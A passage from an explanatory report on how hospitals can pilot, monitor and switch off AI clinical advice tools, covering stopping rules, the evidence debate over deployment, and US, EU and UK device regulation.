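| Worsened plans | 8 | 4 |

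The suggestions seem to have corrected about 30 plans and worsened about 4, though a number as small as 4 could be due to chance. The hospital can learn more by reading the eight worsened plans. In three of them, the clinician dropped a necessary test that the tool hadn't mentioned. In another, a doctor who had meant to lower a dose left it unchanged because the tool didn't flag it.

The tool gave that doctor no advice about doses, but it still affected a dose. A pilot therefore has to record the whole plan, not just the part the tool is supposed to help with. The hospital might also add a line to the screen saying that the tool has not checked any doses, then test whether clinicians take notice of it.

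A pilot of this size can't establish that the tool is safe. Even if none of the 200 plans contained a severe error caused by the advice, the true rate could be as high as 1.5 percent. Clinicians may also behave differently when they know a colleague will check their work.

Next, the hospital compares clinicians who have the tool with clinicians who don't. It should track both patients' outcomes and how long they wait for tests, since extra tests can lengthen the queue. Based on the results, it may withhold a tool that passed the pilot. In the Nigerian study, almost all the anaemia tests that health workers added after reading the advice came back negative. Advice like that is fairly safe for the patient tested, but it may not be worth the money.

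A small hospital can't run a large trial, but it could rely on one from elsewhere if the software version, the patients and the clinicians' experience are similar. It would then run only the silent test and the pilot. If a hospital group can't install the tool everywhere at once, it can draw lots to decide which sites go first. The later sites then serve as a comparison group without delaying the rollout.

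### Stopping rules

The hospital should decide before launch what would make it restrict the tool or switch it off. Once the tool is in use, people who like it can explain each bad case as an exception, and no single case may seem serious enough to act on.

Suppose a panel reviews 300 random consultations a month. In the trial, advice worsened decisions in a potentially harmful way in 0.5 percent of consultations, and the hospital has decided that the benefits justify that rate. The hospital could return the tool to silent running if the panel finds five or more such decisions in a month.

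If the true rate stays at 0.5 percent, about 2 percent of months will reach five by chance, so the hospital has about a one in five chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If the rate rises to 2 percent, the rule has a 72 percent chance of catching the rise in the first month and a 92 percent chance of catching it within two. A limit of four would catch it in the first month 85 percent of the time, but would cause at least one false alarm in more than half of all years. The hospital has to weigh slower detection against more false alarms, just as it weighs worsened decisions against corrected ones.

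A monthly count detects only fairly common problems, so the hospital needs other rules too. It should pause the tool after any death or serious injury that independent reviewers attribute to the advice. After a major update, it should return the tool to silent running until it passes the first test again. If the losses are concentrated in one group of patients, the hospital can switch the tool off for that group alone.

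The hospital should also stop using a tool that no longer helps. Clinicians who have seen too many useless suggestions may start ignoring the good ones, and then even a harmless tool wastes their time. To detect this, the hospital can keep hiding the advice in a small random share of consultations, so that it still has a comparison group once everyone uses the tool.

Whoever can switch the tool off should not be the person who championed it.

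### Is there enough evidence to start?

People who agree on these stages may still disagree about whether any tool is ready for patients. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, from July 2026, makes the case for waiting with *undifferentiated* patients, who arrive with symptoms nobody has yet assessed. It argues that the studies people cite as proof of readiness left out the most dangerous cases.

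In one of those studies, an AI interviewed 100 urgent care patients before their appointments, but clinic staff had already decided that none needed emergency care, and a physician supervised every conversation. In another, an autonomous system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3 percent of the encounters in which the system was confident enough, and in 87 percent of the others.

The paper also describes a test of models on 1,000 simulated headache consultations. When the researchers cut the patient's history to a fifth, the share of cases in which models identified too little information for a decision rose only from 5.2 to 13.8 percent. A patient whose headache peaked within seconds may be bleeding around the brain. If she doesn't mention the sudden onset and the model doesn't prompt her for it, she could be sent home.

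This evidence is strong, but it is about software that triages patients with little or no clinician involvement. The paper's stated concern is "not clinician-facing aids", so it can't settle whether a doctor should have a chatbot. Part of the argument still applies to doctors, though. A clinician who forgets to ask how suddenly the headache began passes the same incomplete history to the tool, and may take its answer as confirmation that the headache is harmless. The Kenyan trial excluded emergencies, so it can't show how often this happens with very sick patients.

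The other side argues that patients also suffer while hospitals and regulators wait. At the Kenyan clinics, physicians found fewer treatment errors when the clinician had the tool. Normand and colleagues note that the NHS in England lacks the staff to meet its targets for medication reviews, although targeted reviews reduce injuries from drugs. They cite estimates that medication errors cause 1,700 to 22,000 deaths a year in the UK. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that poorly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools. Its members include companies that make such tools.

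The Kenyan trial gives a rough idea of the effect a delay might have. The clinics handled about 78,000 consultations in three months, or about 313,000 a year. The adjusted estimate was five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients. If that held for every consultation, a year's delay would mean about 1,600 extra treatment failures. Across the trial's interval, the result ranges from about 4,100 extra failures to about 300 fewer.

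Supporters of waiting can reply that nobody has shown these tools save lives, and that the better ratings in Kenya didn't come with clearly better outcomes. Most treatment failures are also much less serious than a missed brain haemorrhage, which is the sort of case the studies left out. Supporters of earlier use can answer that the realistic alternative at these clinics is a clinician who already makes many mistakes, and that those mistakes would continue throughout any trial large enough to rule out rare harms.

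A limited start is compatible with both arguments. The case for deploying quickly is strongest when a clinician makes the decision and the patients are of a kind researchers have already studied, while emergencies and software that acts alone give the most reason to wait. A clinic could therefore introduce the tool for ordinary visits, choose at random which clinicians get it first, and set it to show no advice for patients with signs of an emergency.

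*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* also proposes a test that a hospital could add to the silent stage. Evaluators remove a decisive detail from a case and check whether the tool asks for it or recommends urgent care. They also have to count needless escalations, because a tool that sends everyone to the emergency department would otherwise get a perfect score.

### What the rules require

In the United States, some decision support software falls outside device regulation because a clinician can check it. Under the law that FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets, software isn't a medical device if it meets four conditions:

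1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
2. It works from ordinary medical information about the patient or from sources such as guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

The fourth condition concerns whether the software enables clinicians to do the review, and developers don't have to show that clinicians actually do it. The FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how the software works, how it performed in validation studies and what information is missing for a particular patient. It adds that they may need to test usability in some cases. None of this requires developers to measure worsened decisions, and the guidance isn't binding.

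In its guidance, the FDA warns that automation bias can cause errors of commission and omission and gets worse when a decision is urgent. For that reason, software for time-critical decisions can't meet the fourth condition. But clinicians who have time aren't necessarily safe. In the planted-error trial, physicians had 75 minutes for six cases, and flawed advice still lowered their scores.

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA hasn't explained which decisions count as time-critical. It also says the guidance doesn't address AI, which leaves it unclear how a chatbot could show a clinician the real basis for its advice. The skin experiment showed that a fluent explanation may not give that basis.

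The third condition favours lists of options over a single directive, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. One of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic for a clinician to consider. In Kenya, inappropriate drugs were the most common problem with the tool's harmful advice. The experiments on sepsis and radiology do not clearly show that a list is safer than a single recommendation.

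These conditions depend little on measured harm. The imaginary hospital's tool would probably qualify for the exemption when it suggests missed tests. Its dose advice was potentially harmful 12 times as often, but might qualify too if it used routine laboratory results and the decisions weren't urgent.

The FDA may change its approach to software that does count as a device. In August 2026 it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that creates no new requirements. The agency suggests judging risk by how directive or autonomous the software is and how serious the consequences of a wrong output could be. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA would first test a device's clinical knowledge and safety much as medical schools test trainees. It would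 then ask for evidence from realistic use, which could range from a retrospective test on patient data or a silent deployment to a randomised study.

A silent deployment can't reveal worsened decisions, and a randomised study can count them only if it records each clinician's plan before the advice appears. The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval if monitoring afterwards is closer, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). That approach makes sense only if the monitoring can detect worsened decisions, and incident reports alone probably can't detect them.

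European law has no comparable exemption for software that a clinician can check. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software intended to inform diagnosis or treatment is at least a class IIa device, so an independent body has to assess it before sale. The class rises with the harm a wrong decision could cause. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need this kind of assessment. These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. When they do, developers will have to design the systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias, and hospitals will have to assign the oversight to people with suitable training.

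Great Britain regulates this software under its Medical Devices Regulations 2002. Since June 2025, manufacturers there have had stricter duties to monitor devices in use and report serious incidents. In England, the NHS standard DCB0160 requires organisations that adopt health software to assess its hazards and appoint a clinical safety officer. A hospital could use that assessment to set out its stages and stopping rules, but neither the standard nor the European laws require hospitals to count worsened decisions.

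In the EU, the UK and the United States, a product is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. A doctor who consults a general chatbot may therefore be using software that no regulator has assessed for that use.

All three systems give some credit to human review, and the American one can exempt a tool because review is possible. The evidence supports treating review as a partial safeguard and measuring how well it works. In the Kenyan safety review, clinicians stopped less than half of the harmful advice from reaching the final record. A regulator could require developers to report corrected and worsened decisions for each task and type of clinician, with the same figures for a comparison group that reconsiders its plans without advice.

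People disagree about who should do that work. The FDA's paper drew more than 500 comments with competing views, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing healthcare providers want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. That is reasonable for the accuracy of the advice, but developers can't tell how often the advice leads clinicians to abandon a correct decision unless hospitals record what the clinicians had planned to do before seeing it.
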